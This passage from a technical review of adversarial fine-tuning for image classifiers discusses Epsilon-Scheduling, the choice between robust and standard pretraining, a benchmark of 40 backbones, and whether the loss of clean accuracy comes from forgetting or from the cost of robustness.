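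Hua and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust pretrained model, but other researchers dispute this. Most publicly available models are not robust, so engineers who start from them need another way to avoid early damage.

### Delayed task adaptation

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, studied how this damage develops. They attached random heads to two non-robust backbones, Swin and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT), and trained all the weights for 50 epochs on five datasets. They kept the perturbation budget constant within each run and repeated the runs with budgets from 1/255 to 9/255.

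Even at a perturbation size of 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 it was at least 10 points lower in every case, and some runs ended below 5%.

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With a constant perturbation of 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and only after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs of similar aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay as the time until validation accuracy passed 5%, and found that its correlation with the loss of clean accuracy was above 0.9.

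This correlation does not show that the delay causes the loss, because a hard task could cause both. But a run that starts learning at epoch 30 has only 20 epochs left, and the learning rate is falling by then.

During the delay, the model may be giving nearly the same prediction for every image. When Swin trained on Stanford Cars at 4/255, its loss was almost the same on clean and perturbed images for the first 20 epochs, which would happen if an attack had little effect on its predictions. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, so a model that assigns them equal probability has a loss of ln 196, or about 5.3, with or without an attack. A non-robust model that is confidently wrong under attack has a higher loss. Spreading probability across the classes is therefore an easy way to lower the loss early in training, even though it discards much of what the model learned in pretraining.

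### Epsilon-Scheduling

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and raises the perturbation budget gradually. If ε is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is

ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁,
ε(t) = ε · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂,
ε(t) = ε for t ≥ T₂.

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 for all tasks, based on their earlier runs. In ordinary fine-tuning on FGVC-Aircraft, Swin had reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11. Under constant attacks, the average delay had lasted until around epoch 37. The timetable is then:

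| Epoch | Share of target budget | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 20% | 0.8/255 | 1.6/255 |
| 22 | 40% | 1.6/255 | 3.2/255 |
| 27 | 60% | 2.4/255 | 4.8/255 |
| 32 | 80% | 3.2/255 | 6.4/255 |
| 37 to 50 | 100% | 4/255 | 8/255 |

On Stanford Cars, Swin's clean loss fell quickly in the opening phase while its loss under attack rose. Once the perturbations began, the loss under attack fell and the clean loss barely increased. By about epoch 37, the loss under attack was similar to the constant-budget run's, but the clean loss was much lower. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the schedule leads training to a different solution.

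### Results on six backbones

The main comparison covers six non-robust backbones and five datasets: FGVC-Aircraft, Caltech-256, Stanford Cars, CUB200 and Stanford Dogs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten steps of APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. The table gives averages over the five datasets at a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Backbone | Constant, clean | Scheduled, clean | Constant, robust | Scheduled, robust |
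|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.29% | 70.96% | 16.89% | 22.66% |
| Swin | 56.40% | 79.78% | 32.08% | 39.50% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.14% | 84.05% | 37.59% | 45.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.26% | 67.76% | 16.99% | 20.13% |
| CLIP ViT | 12.73% | 73.77% | 5.74% | 39.14% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.09% | 80.74% | 14.38% | 49.09% |

Averaged across all backbones, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 38.2% to 76.2% and robust accuracy from 20.6% to 36.0%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 19.4% to 69.3% and robust accuracy from 8.2% to 21.7%. Clean accuracy was higher with the schedule in all 60 comparisons.

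The largest gains came where constant attacks had prevented the model from learning the task. On Stanford Cars at 4/255, CLIP ConvNeXt's clean accuracy rose from 2.8% to 90.9% and its robust accuracy from 1.6% to 74.1%.

Where constant attacks had worked reasonably well, the schedule often reduced robustness somewhat. For ViT on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 56.40% to 70.69%, but robust accuracy fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. All four backbones without CLIP pretraining showed this pattern on that dataset, gaining an average of 11.7 points in clean accuracy and losing 4.0 in robust accuracy. Overall, constant attacks gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 comparisons at 4/255 and three of the 30 at 8/255. (The paper's text gives two at 8/255, but its table shows three.) Ngnawé and colleagues still prefer the schedule in such cases because it gives higher accuracy averaged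 over all budgets up to the target.

The schedule is less useful for robust backbones. With a robust ConvNeXt on FGVC-Aircraft at 4/255, it raised clean accuracy from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. The initial training on clean images probably erodes the robustness from pretraining, which RoLI is designed to preserve.

### The effect of each phase

Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin on Stanford Cars:

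| Schedule | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant full budget | 60.2% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Gradual rise over all 50 epochs | 82.3% | 40.3% | 75.4% | 19.9% |
| T₁ = 5, T₂ = 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| T₁ = 12, T₂ = 37 (main setting) | 84.7% | 43.2% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| T₁ = 25, T₂ = 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% | 81.0% | 12.1% |
| Sudden switch to full budget at epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

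The gradual rise accounts for most of the benefit. Even without a clean phase, it brought clean accuracy at 4/255 to within 2.4 points of the main setting. Switching suddenly to a full-strength attack at epoch 12 ruined the model, even though its head and features had adapted to the task by then, so in these runs a trained head did not protect a non-robust backbone.

A longer clean phase can also reduce robustness. When the perturbation budget reached its target at epoch 50, extending the clean phase from 0 to 25 epochs lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 40.3% to 24.8%, while clean accuracy stayed between 82% and 85%. This extension leaves fewer epochs of adversarial training. It may also move the model further from robust solutions, since Li and colleagues found that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness appeared within three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

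Ngnawé and colleagues also tested whether Epsilon-Scheduling helps because of the order of the budgets or because of their smaller average. They drew a random budget between zero and the target for each epoch, so the average was about half the target, almost the same as with Epsilon-Scheduling. For Swin on FGVC-Aircraft at 4/255, clean accuracy was 7.7% with a constant budget, 30.1% with random budgets and 73.8% with Epsilon-Scheduling. Starting with weak attacks therefore matters much more than using weaker attacks on average.

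An automatic version removes the need to choose T₁ in advance. It starts raising the perturbation budget when validation accuracy stops improving and brings the budget to its target in the last epoch. On the same task, this version reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% for the main setting.

### The tuning of the constant-budget baseline

The size of these gains depends on how well Ngnawé and colleagues trained the baseline. They chose the learning rate and weight decay in a 30-minute search that maximised the baseline's clean accuracy, then reused them for the schedule. This appears to favour the baseline, but if accuracy stays near chance for the first 10 to 30 epochs, a short search may show little difference between good and bad settings.

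Their ablations cover the shape of the schedule but not the learning rate, the length of training or linear probing before fine-tuning. Each of these could narrow the gap. A lower learning rate might prevent the early collapse, and more epochs would give the model time to recover from the delay. Linear probing would replace the random head with a trained one before fine-tuning, although the failed switch at epoch 12 suggests this might not be enough alone.

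That failure may also mean that the learning rate was too high. The model had already learned the task, but it fell to 1.9% clean accuracy and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs. The baseline seems unstable too. Its clean accuracy for Swin on Stanford Cars at 8/255 is 13.2% in the paper's main results and 6.5% in the ablation.

Other studies have used a constant perturbation budget without such failures. Schlarmann and colleagues did so with CLIP at 4/255, but their conditions were easier because they had more than a million training images and used class texts instead of a randomly initialized head.

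A closer comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, by some of the same researchers. It also uses random heads, small datasets and a constant perturbation budget of 4/255, but it fits the settings better to each model by running a separate hyperparameter search for every configuration and using different learning rates for the head and the backbone. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best models were often convolutional networks with standard supervised pretraining, so a constant budget can work from a non-robust backbone.

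The schedule's advantage is more convincing where the baseline had clearly learned the task. On Stanford Cars at 4/255, ConvNeXt reached 69.6% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy with a constant budget, and 88.9% and 57.7% with the schedule, though better tuning might shrink that gap. Near-zero baselines, such as CLIP ConvNeXt's 2.8% on the same dataset, are much less reliable evidence of what the schedule adds.

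The RoLI and Epsilon-Scheduling studies tested models only on the task used for fine-tuning, so they provide no comparable evidence about zero-shot accuracy. Starting with clean training could even reduce zero-shot accuracy, since Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on clean TinyImageNet images was enough to lower its average accuracy.

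## Which pretrained model to start from

RoLI starts from a robust backbone, while Epsilon-Scheduling starts from a standard one. Researchers disagree about which is better, and engineers who choose a standard backbone still have to choose among many kinds of standard pretraining. Both questions arise mainly in the downstream setting. In the zero-shot setting, a robust ImageNet classifier cannot replace CLIP because it has no text encoder.

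### The case for robust pretraining

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They fine-tuned it adversarially for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and compared it with a network trained adversarially from scratch for 100 epochs. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

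| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Robust pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust pretraining added about ten points of robust accuracy but left clean accuracy unchanged. The gain did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes before pretraining a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. They also report that pretraining without adversarial attacks did not provide substantial robustness.

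In *TWINS*, Liu and colleagues compared a robust ResNet50 with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. The ordinary model did considerably worse after plain adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255. They concluded that the main problem in fine-tuning is keeping the robustness from pretraining. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) also used adversarially pretrained ResNets, so they tested how to make good use of a robust model rather than whether to choose one.

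Hua and colleagues, who developed RoLI, made the most detailed comparison. They fine-tuned all the weights with a constant perturbation budget of 8/255, starting with a random head, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-10 at the same budget.

| Backbone and pretraining | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, standard ImageNet | 87.91% | 50.45% | 52.82% | 25.91% |
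| ViT, CLIP | 78.53% | 45.26% | 37.16% | 5.29% |
| ViT, robust ImageNet | 89.32% | 51.62% | 71.01% | 36.68% |
| Swin, standard ImageNet | 87.54% | 51.79% | 62.71% | 34.77% |
| Swin, robust ImageNet | 93.02% | 59.12% | 77.35% | 49.13% |

Here, starting from a robust pretrained model also improved clean accuracy, by 15 to 18 points on Caltech-256. On CIFAR-10, which has more training images, the gain was only 1.4 points for ViT and 5.5 for Swin.

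The difference was even larger when Hua and colleagues trained only a few parameters. With LoRA on Caltech-256, a ViT with robust pretraining reached 75.22% clean accuracy, while one with standard pretraining reached 1.01%. Guessing among the dataset's 257 classes would give about 0.4%, so the ViT with standard pretraining had failed to learn the task. LoRA and bias-only tuning failed in the same way on a Swin with standard pretraining.

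These failures resemble the ones that Ngnawé and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned ordinary backbones with full-strength attacks from the first epoch. Raising the attack budget gradually prevented most of them. A robust start may therefore help partly by making training less likely to collapse, which an engineer can also achieve by raising the budget gradually. The tuning may also have favoured the robust models, because the paper lists one chosen learning rate per method and dataset, and that rate may have suited them better than the standard models.

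Starting from a robust model does not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy either. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the robust Swin reached 98.66% on CIFAR-10 and 87.89% on Caltech-256. Adversarial fine-tuning of the same backbone gave clean accuracy 5.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 points lower on Caltech-256.

It may make training faster, though. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports a version of RoLI that replaces PGD with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. On Stanford Dogs, using PGD in both of RoLI's stages took 4.2 times as long as using FGSM and raised robust accuracy by only 0.08 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255.

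### The case for standard pretraining

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) aimed to train the most robust ImageNet classifier possible. They trained networks adversarially for 50 epochs at 4/255, starting either from random weights or from a model already trained normally on ImageNet. Pretraining added no new images, since both stages used the same dataset. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

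| Architecture | Random start, clean | Standard start, clean | Random start, robust | Standard start, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% | 39.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 62.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 44.3% |

A convolutional stem uses a few small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. Across the six architectures in the experiment, starting from a standard pretrained model raised clean accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 7.0.

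Singh and colleagues think that a low loss on clean images helps in the first stages of adversarial training, even though the model has no robustness yet. Starting from standard pretrained weights also let them use heavy data augmentation, such as blending two photographs into one. ConvNeXt failed to train with these augmentations from random weights. With the pretrained weights, the augmentations raised ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy to 71.0% and robust accuracy to 46.5%. Extending training to 300 epochs brought these to 72.4% and 48.6%. On ViT-S, the augmentations lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and hardly changed robustness.

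The comparison excludes the computation used to train the standard model, so some of the gain may simply come from longer training. It also does not settle the dispute with Hua and colleagues, because it compares the standard start only with a random one and does not include a robust one.

Singh and colleagues also started from robust models once they had them. They took networks trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them for 25 epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 71.7% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 28.7% for XCiT-L, a larger network that another group had trained at 8/255 from scratch. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers-102. The full sequence was therefore ordinary training on ImageNet, adversarial training on ImageNet and adversarial training on the final task.

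They also tested whether starting from a better standard model helps. The candidates had trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. Starting from these models instead of ones trained only on the usual version changed clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points and robust accuracy by at most 0.4. Adversarial training used more than a million images for at least 50 epochs, which may have been enough to erase any initial difference between the models.

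Even with all these improvements, the models lost clean accuracy on the dataset they were pretrained on. The versions with a convolutional stem fell from 79.2%–82.6% before adversarial training to 70.0%–76.3% afterwards.

Starting from a stronger pretrained model may preserve more clean accuracy. At 4/255, the DINOv2 ViT-B that Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned with LORE had 80.2% clean and 49.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while the best ViT-B from Singh and colleagues had 76.3% and 54.7%. The two models also differ in fine-tuning method and in the attacks used to test them, so DINOv2 may not be the reason for the higher clean accuracy.

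### A benchmark of 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares robust and standard starts on a much larger scale. Its 40 backbones have between 5 and 90 million parameters and include convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two. They fall into six groups:

| Pretraining | Backbones |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on one version of ImageNet | 20 |
| Supervised, on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the usual one | 6 |
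| Robust supervised | 5 |
| Self-supervised, on images alone | 4 |
| CLIP-style, on images and text | 3 |
| CLIP-style, then supervised | 2 |

The researchers fine-tuned every backbone with classic adversarial training and with TRADES, at a budget of 4/255. They used three protocols: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, five epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of training only the head. The six datasets cover everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. Together, these combinations gave 1,440 fine-tuned models.

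They tested each model on clean images, on images with common distortions such as blur, snow and compression, and against AutoAttack with three different limits on the perturbation. The limits applied to the largest change to any pixel value, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the sum of the absolute changes. The training attacks used only the first limit.

Two scores combine the results. Each pairing of a dataset with a test condition acts as a voter v, so there are 30 voters. If a(i, v) is the accuracy of configuration i for that voter, r(i, v) its rank and m(v) the number of ranks, the scores are

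Borda(i) = Σᵥ ( m(v) − r(i, v) ) and Sum(i) = Σᵥ a(i, v).

A configuration's Borda score increases with the number of other configurations it beats, regardless of the margin. Its sum score is the total of its accuracies, so dividing it by 30 gives the average accuracy.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the winner by both scores was ConvNeXt-B with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k) and the TRADES loss. Its average accuracy was 66.0%. The best robustly pretrained model, also a ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, came ninth by Borda score with 55.4%.

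The order changed when training was more limited. With five epochs, robustly pretrained models took the first three places by Borda score, and with only the head trained they took the first eight. But all the models did much worse under these protocols. The highest average accuracy was 25.8% after five epochs and 30.4% with head-only training. (The paper describes the winner's 50-epoch score as 61% higher than the best five-epoch score. In fact the five-epoch score is 61% lower, and the winner's is more than two and a half times as high.)

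### What the scores hide

Only six of the 30 voters are based on clean accuracy, and the published rankings do not list it separately. A model with accuracies of 90% on clean images, 80% on distorted ones, and 50%, 50% and 30% under the three attacks would average 60%. So would a model with 75%, 70%, 55%, 55% and 45%, although its clean accuracy is 15 points lower.

The problem is less serious after 50 epochs because models that did well under one condition usually did well under the others. The average rank correlation between conditions was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the top-ranked model is likely to have high clean accuracy too. On the everyday objects and the satellite images, the best configurations scored above 80% under every condition, including clean images.

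The Borda rankings for the shorter protocols are harder to trust. With head-only training, EfficientNet-B0 came ninth with an average accuracy of 3.3%, two places above a Swin-B with 26.7%. This probably happened because EfficientNet-B0 had learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same answer for every image. Attacks barely change such a model's answers, so it keeps a few per cent accuracy, while an accurate model without robustness drops to zero. Three of the five conditions are attacks, so a model that has learned almost nothing can outrank an accurate one in most conditions.

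Robustly pretrained models still had the highest average accuracy under both shorter protocols, but standard models were close behind. With head-only training, the best robust model averaged 30.4%, and EVA-02, a standard transformer, averaged 27.0%. Most of EVA-02's score probably came from clean and distorted images, since Hua and colleagues found that training only the head gives a standard backbone almost no robustness.

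### The same backbone with and without robust pretraining

The winning model had seen far more pretraining images than any of the robust models, so its win is weak evidence about robust pretraining itself. A fairer comparison uses the five architectures that the benchmark includes in both standard and robust versions, all pretrained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. Four of the robust versions came from Singh and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy over the 30 voters with TRADES.

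| Backbone | 50 epochs, standard | 50 epochs, robust | 5 epochs, standard | 5 epochs, robust | Head only, standard | Head only, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.6% | 32.8% | 10.9% | 14.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| DeiT-S | 22.9% | 44.0% | 18.0% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 23.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% | 18.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 25.2% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 5.8% |
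| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% | 21.4% | 11.2% | 18.7% | 11.3% |

After 50 epochs, robust pretraining helped three backbones and harmed two, with an average gain of 2.3 points. For ConvNeXt-B, the gain was 0.7 points, or one place in the ranking. Pretraining the standard ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-22k instead raised its average by 11.3 points. The loss function also mattered more than robust pretraining. Switching to classic adversarial training lowered the standard ConvNeXt-B from 54.7% to 48.0% and the robust one from 55.4% to 45.9%.

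The results for short training are less clear than the Borda ranking suggests. With five epochs, the version with standard pretraining had the higher average for three of the five backbones. With head-only training, robust pretraining greatly helped the three smaller backbones but harmed the two larger ones.

The poor results of the large robust models are suspicious. The robust ViT-B averaged 5.8% with head-only training. Hua and colleagues also trained only the head of a robust ViT-B, on Caltech-256, and reached 79.35% clean and 48.22% robust accuracy at twice the perturbation budget. Differences in datasets and conditions hardly explain such a large gap. The benchmark gave each configuration 140 minutes to search for good settings, so larger models had fewer attempts. There may also have been a technical problem with these backbones.

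This weakens the paper's claim that robust pretraining has limited benefit for larger models. The claim comes from comparing three medium-sized robust backbones with two large ones, including the doubtful ViT-B.

The paper also recommends fine-tuning a robust model with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. But all five robust backbones had classic adversarial pretraining, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES, which did better in the benchmark overall. The improvement could therefore come from TRADES itself rather than from changing the loss.

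### How far training time settles the dispute

Training time explains part of the disagreement. A standard backbone has to learn robustness during fine-tuning, and it cannot do this well in five epochs or when only the head is trained. Longer training lets its features change, so starting from a robust model matters less. Singh and colleagues trained their standard models for at least 50 epochs on more than a million images, which is far more training than most engineers can do for a single task.

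But Hua and colleagues also trained for 20 to 60 epochs and still found a large advantage for robust models. On Caltech-256, they used 14,649 images for 40 epochs, or about 590,000 perturbed images in total. The largest dataset in the benchmark supplied about 350,000 over 50 epochs, so their standard models had more training than the benchmark's.

Perturbation size is a more likely reason for this difference. Hua et al. and Liu et al. trained at 8/255, twice the benchmark's budget. When Ngnawé et al. doubled a constant budget in the same way, the average clean accuracy of ordinary backbones halved. The benchmark also used separate learning rates for the head and the backbone, which may have protected the pretrained features from the randomly initialized head.

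The better starting point also depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues used ResNet50, which did better in the benchmark from a robust start, even after 50 epochs. The strongest results from standard pretraining came from ConvNeXt, which neither they nor Hua and colleagues tested. A robust start is the safer choice for short training, large perturbations or updates to only a few parameters. With a modern convolutional network, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and time to tune the settings, a standard model pretrained on more data can do better.

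### Kinds of standard pretraining

The choice among standard models depends heavily on architecture. The next table gives average accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES for the two backbones that the benchmark tested with the most kinds of pretraining.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, usual ImageNet | 54.7% | 41.7% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | 30.7% |
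| Supervised, ImageNet-22k, then usual ImageNet | 56.7% | 25.9% |
| CLIP-style, LAION-2B | 64.7% | 42.8% |
| CLIP-style, then supervised | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Masked images (MAE) | not tested | 36.4% |
| Self-distillation (DINO) | not tested | 17.8% |

Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k was the best choice for ConvNeXt-B and one of the worst for ViT-B. Adding supervised training after CLIP-style pretraining lowered ConvNeXt-B's average by 15.9 points but raised ViT-B's by 8.0. Each result comes from a single pretrained model, so these differences may reflect the details of that model's training, or how well its settings suited it, rather than the kind of pretraining.

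The results for two-step pretraining help explain why Singh and colleagues gained nothing from ImageNet-21k. After pretraining on it, their models were trained further on ImageNet-1k. In the benchmark, ConvNeXt-B pretrained in these two steps scored only two points higher than with ImageNet-1k alone, while ConvNeXt-B pretrained only on ImageNet-21k scored more than 11 points higher. The smaller ConvNeXt-T instead did better with the second step (55.0%) than without it (50.2%).

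CLIP-style pretraining came close to the best result on ConvNeXt-B and did slightly better than supervised ImageNet training on ViT-B. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, however, the CLIP ViT did poorly. In Ngnawé and colleagues' tests, a CLIP ViT was unusually prone to collapse with a constant budget but learned well with their schedule. CLIP may therefore be a good starting point that needs gentle training.

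The paper reports that the CLIP-style group had the highest mean Borda score of any pretraining type. However, the group has only three backbones, and two of them are ConvNeXt-B, the strongest architecture in the study. The supervised group contains all the small networks, which lowers its average.

Masked-image pretraining hides parts of a picture and trains the model to fill them in. The largest EVA-02 model, pretrained this way on ImageNet-22k, came sixth with an average accuracy of 58.7%. That was well above the 36.4% of the ViT-B pretrained with MAE, another masked-image method, but EVA-02 has a newer design and saw more pretraining data. In DINO, a student network learns to match a teacher's output for different views of the same picture, and the teacher is a running average of the student. With TRADES, DINO had the lowest average of any ViT-B, at 17.8%. Classic adversarial training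 raised it only to 22.1%. These results are for the original DINO and may not apply to DINOv2, which was pretrained on far more images.

Some self-supervised models are slightly harder to attack than supervised ones before any adversarial training. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one, mostly using ResNet50. Averaged over several attacks on ImageNet, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. For MoCoV3, which learns by telling pictures apart, it fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, and for DINO from 75.3% to 34.2%. On other datasets, MoCoV3 led the supervised model by nine points under attack when Çağatan and colleagues trained only the head. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the self-supervised models' advantage narrowed considerably, so it may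 not last through adversarial fine-tuning either.

The schedule experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues give the most direct comparison of clean accuracy alone. At 4/255, average clean accuracy was 7 to 13 points higher with ConvNeXt than with ViT. CLIP pretraining had a smaller effect, lowering it by about three points for ConvNeXt and raising it by about three for ViT.

An engineer with many candidates does not have to fully fine-tune them all. In the benchmark, results from training only the head with TRADES were the best low-compute predictor of how configurations would compare after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

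## Whether the loss is forgetting or the price of robustness

Adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers clean accuracy, even when the starting model is good, and there are two main explanations. One is that the model forgets, because training on a narrow set of images overwrites abilities it could have kept. Better anchoring, meaning a loss or constraint that ties the model to the original, should then prevent the damage. The other is that robustness itself lowers accuracy, because the model has to stop using cues that small perturbations can change. In that case, anchoring only moves the model along a trade-off curve, and restoring clean accuracy reduces robustness.

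### The theoretical case for a price

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a classification task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is small.

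Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but for a positive example the mean of all 10,000 has an expected value of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this mean is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the expected value to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The attack cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

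Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

p / (1 − p) · δ,

where p is how often the reliable feature is right. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

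The factor of 19 comes from examples in which the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean data, they disagree mostly in the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak features, but under attack they disagree mostly in the 95% of cases where the reliable feature is right. Following the reliable feature therefore lowers clean accuracy by up to 5 points and raises robust accuracy by up to 95 points.

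More training data would not remove the limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets.

### Whether a robust and accurate classifier exists

The limit depends on the two classes overlapping, and classes of photographs may not overlap in this way. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each image was from the nearest training image of a different class, using the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest such pair was 54/255 apart, while the usual perturbation budget is 8/255. In a subset of ImageNet, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, the closest pair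 was 46/255 apart.

They proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose all images of different classes are at least 46/255 apart, and an attacker can move an image by 4/255. The altered image is within 4/255 of its own class and at least 42/255 from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. The same holds whenever the attacker can move an image by less than half the gap.

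However, this classifier would require access to every possible image of each class, and a real training set contains only a sample. The measured gaps are also weak evidence that a network could learn the task. Two different photographs usually differ by more than 46/255 in at least one pixel, so most images would probably pass the test even with random labels.

Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to current training methods. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so at least part of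 that network's loss of clean accuracy was avoidable.

A robust classifier may also exist but require far too much data to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proved this with another artificial task. Each example has several large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. The label also depends on the large features, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner can only memorise case by case.

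With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses one tiny feature and 16 large features, which have 65,536 possible combinations. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right on clean inputs. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each combination of large features. The training examples cover at most 1.5% of these combinations, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, which limits its average robust accuracy to 50.8%.

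Prach and Lampert found a similar but less extreme pattern in the real images of CIFAR-10. The data vary so little along some directions that a robust classifier cannot use them, yet an ordinary network can classify images accurately from those directions alone. More training data also reliably improved robust accuracy.

None of these results settles the question for CLIP. Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable when a network of limited size learns robustness from about a million photographs, even if nothing inherent in the images requires it. This loss would shrink with more data, so it could easily be mistaken for forgetting.

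### Fine-tuning without attacks

Fine-tuning on clean images tests forgetting more directly, because it changes the model without making it robust. Three groups ran this test on CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. The table gives average clean accuracies, and the averages for the two TinyImageNet studies include TinyImageNet itself.

| Study | Fine-tuning images | Original CLIP | After clean fine-tuning | After adversarial fine-tuning |
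|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 59.98% | 54.76% | 46.99% |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 64.42% | 54.37% | 43.36% |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 62.03% | 60.46% | 51.35% |

Clean fine-tuning caused 40% to 48% as much loss as adversarial fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, but only 15% as much on ImageNet. The ImageNet runs are less comparable because the clean run used 100,000 images and the adversarial run used more than a million. The rest of the loss is not necessarily due to robustness itself, since training on perturbed images also moves the weights further than clean training does and may cause more forgetting.

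Fine-tuning greatly reduced some abilities even without attacks. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on clean images, its accuracy on Food101, a dataset of dishes, fell from 83.89% to 47.10%, while its accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 57.26% to 79.04%. Their adversarial fine-tuning also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, to 73.83%. The model was evidently losing other abilities as it learned TinyImageNet.

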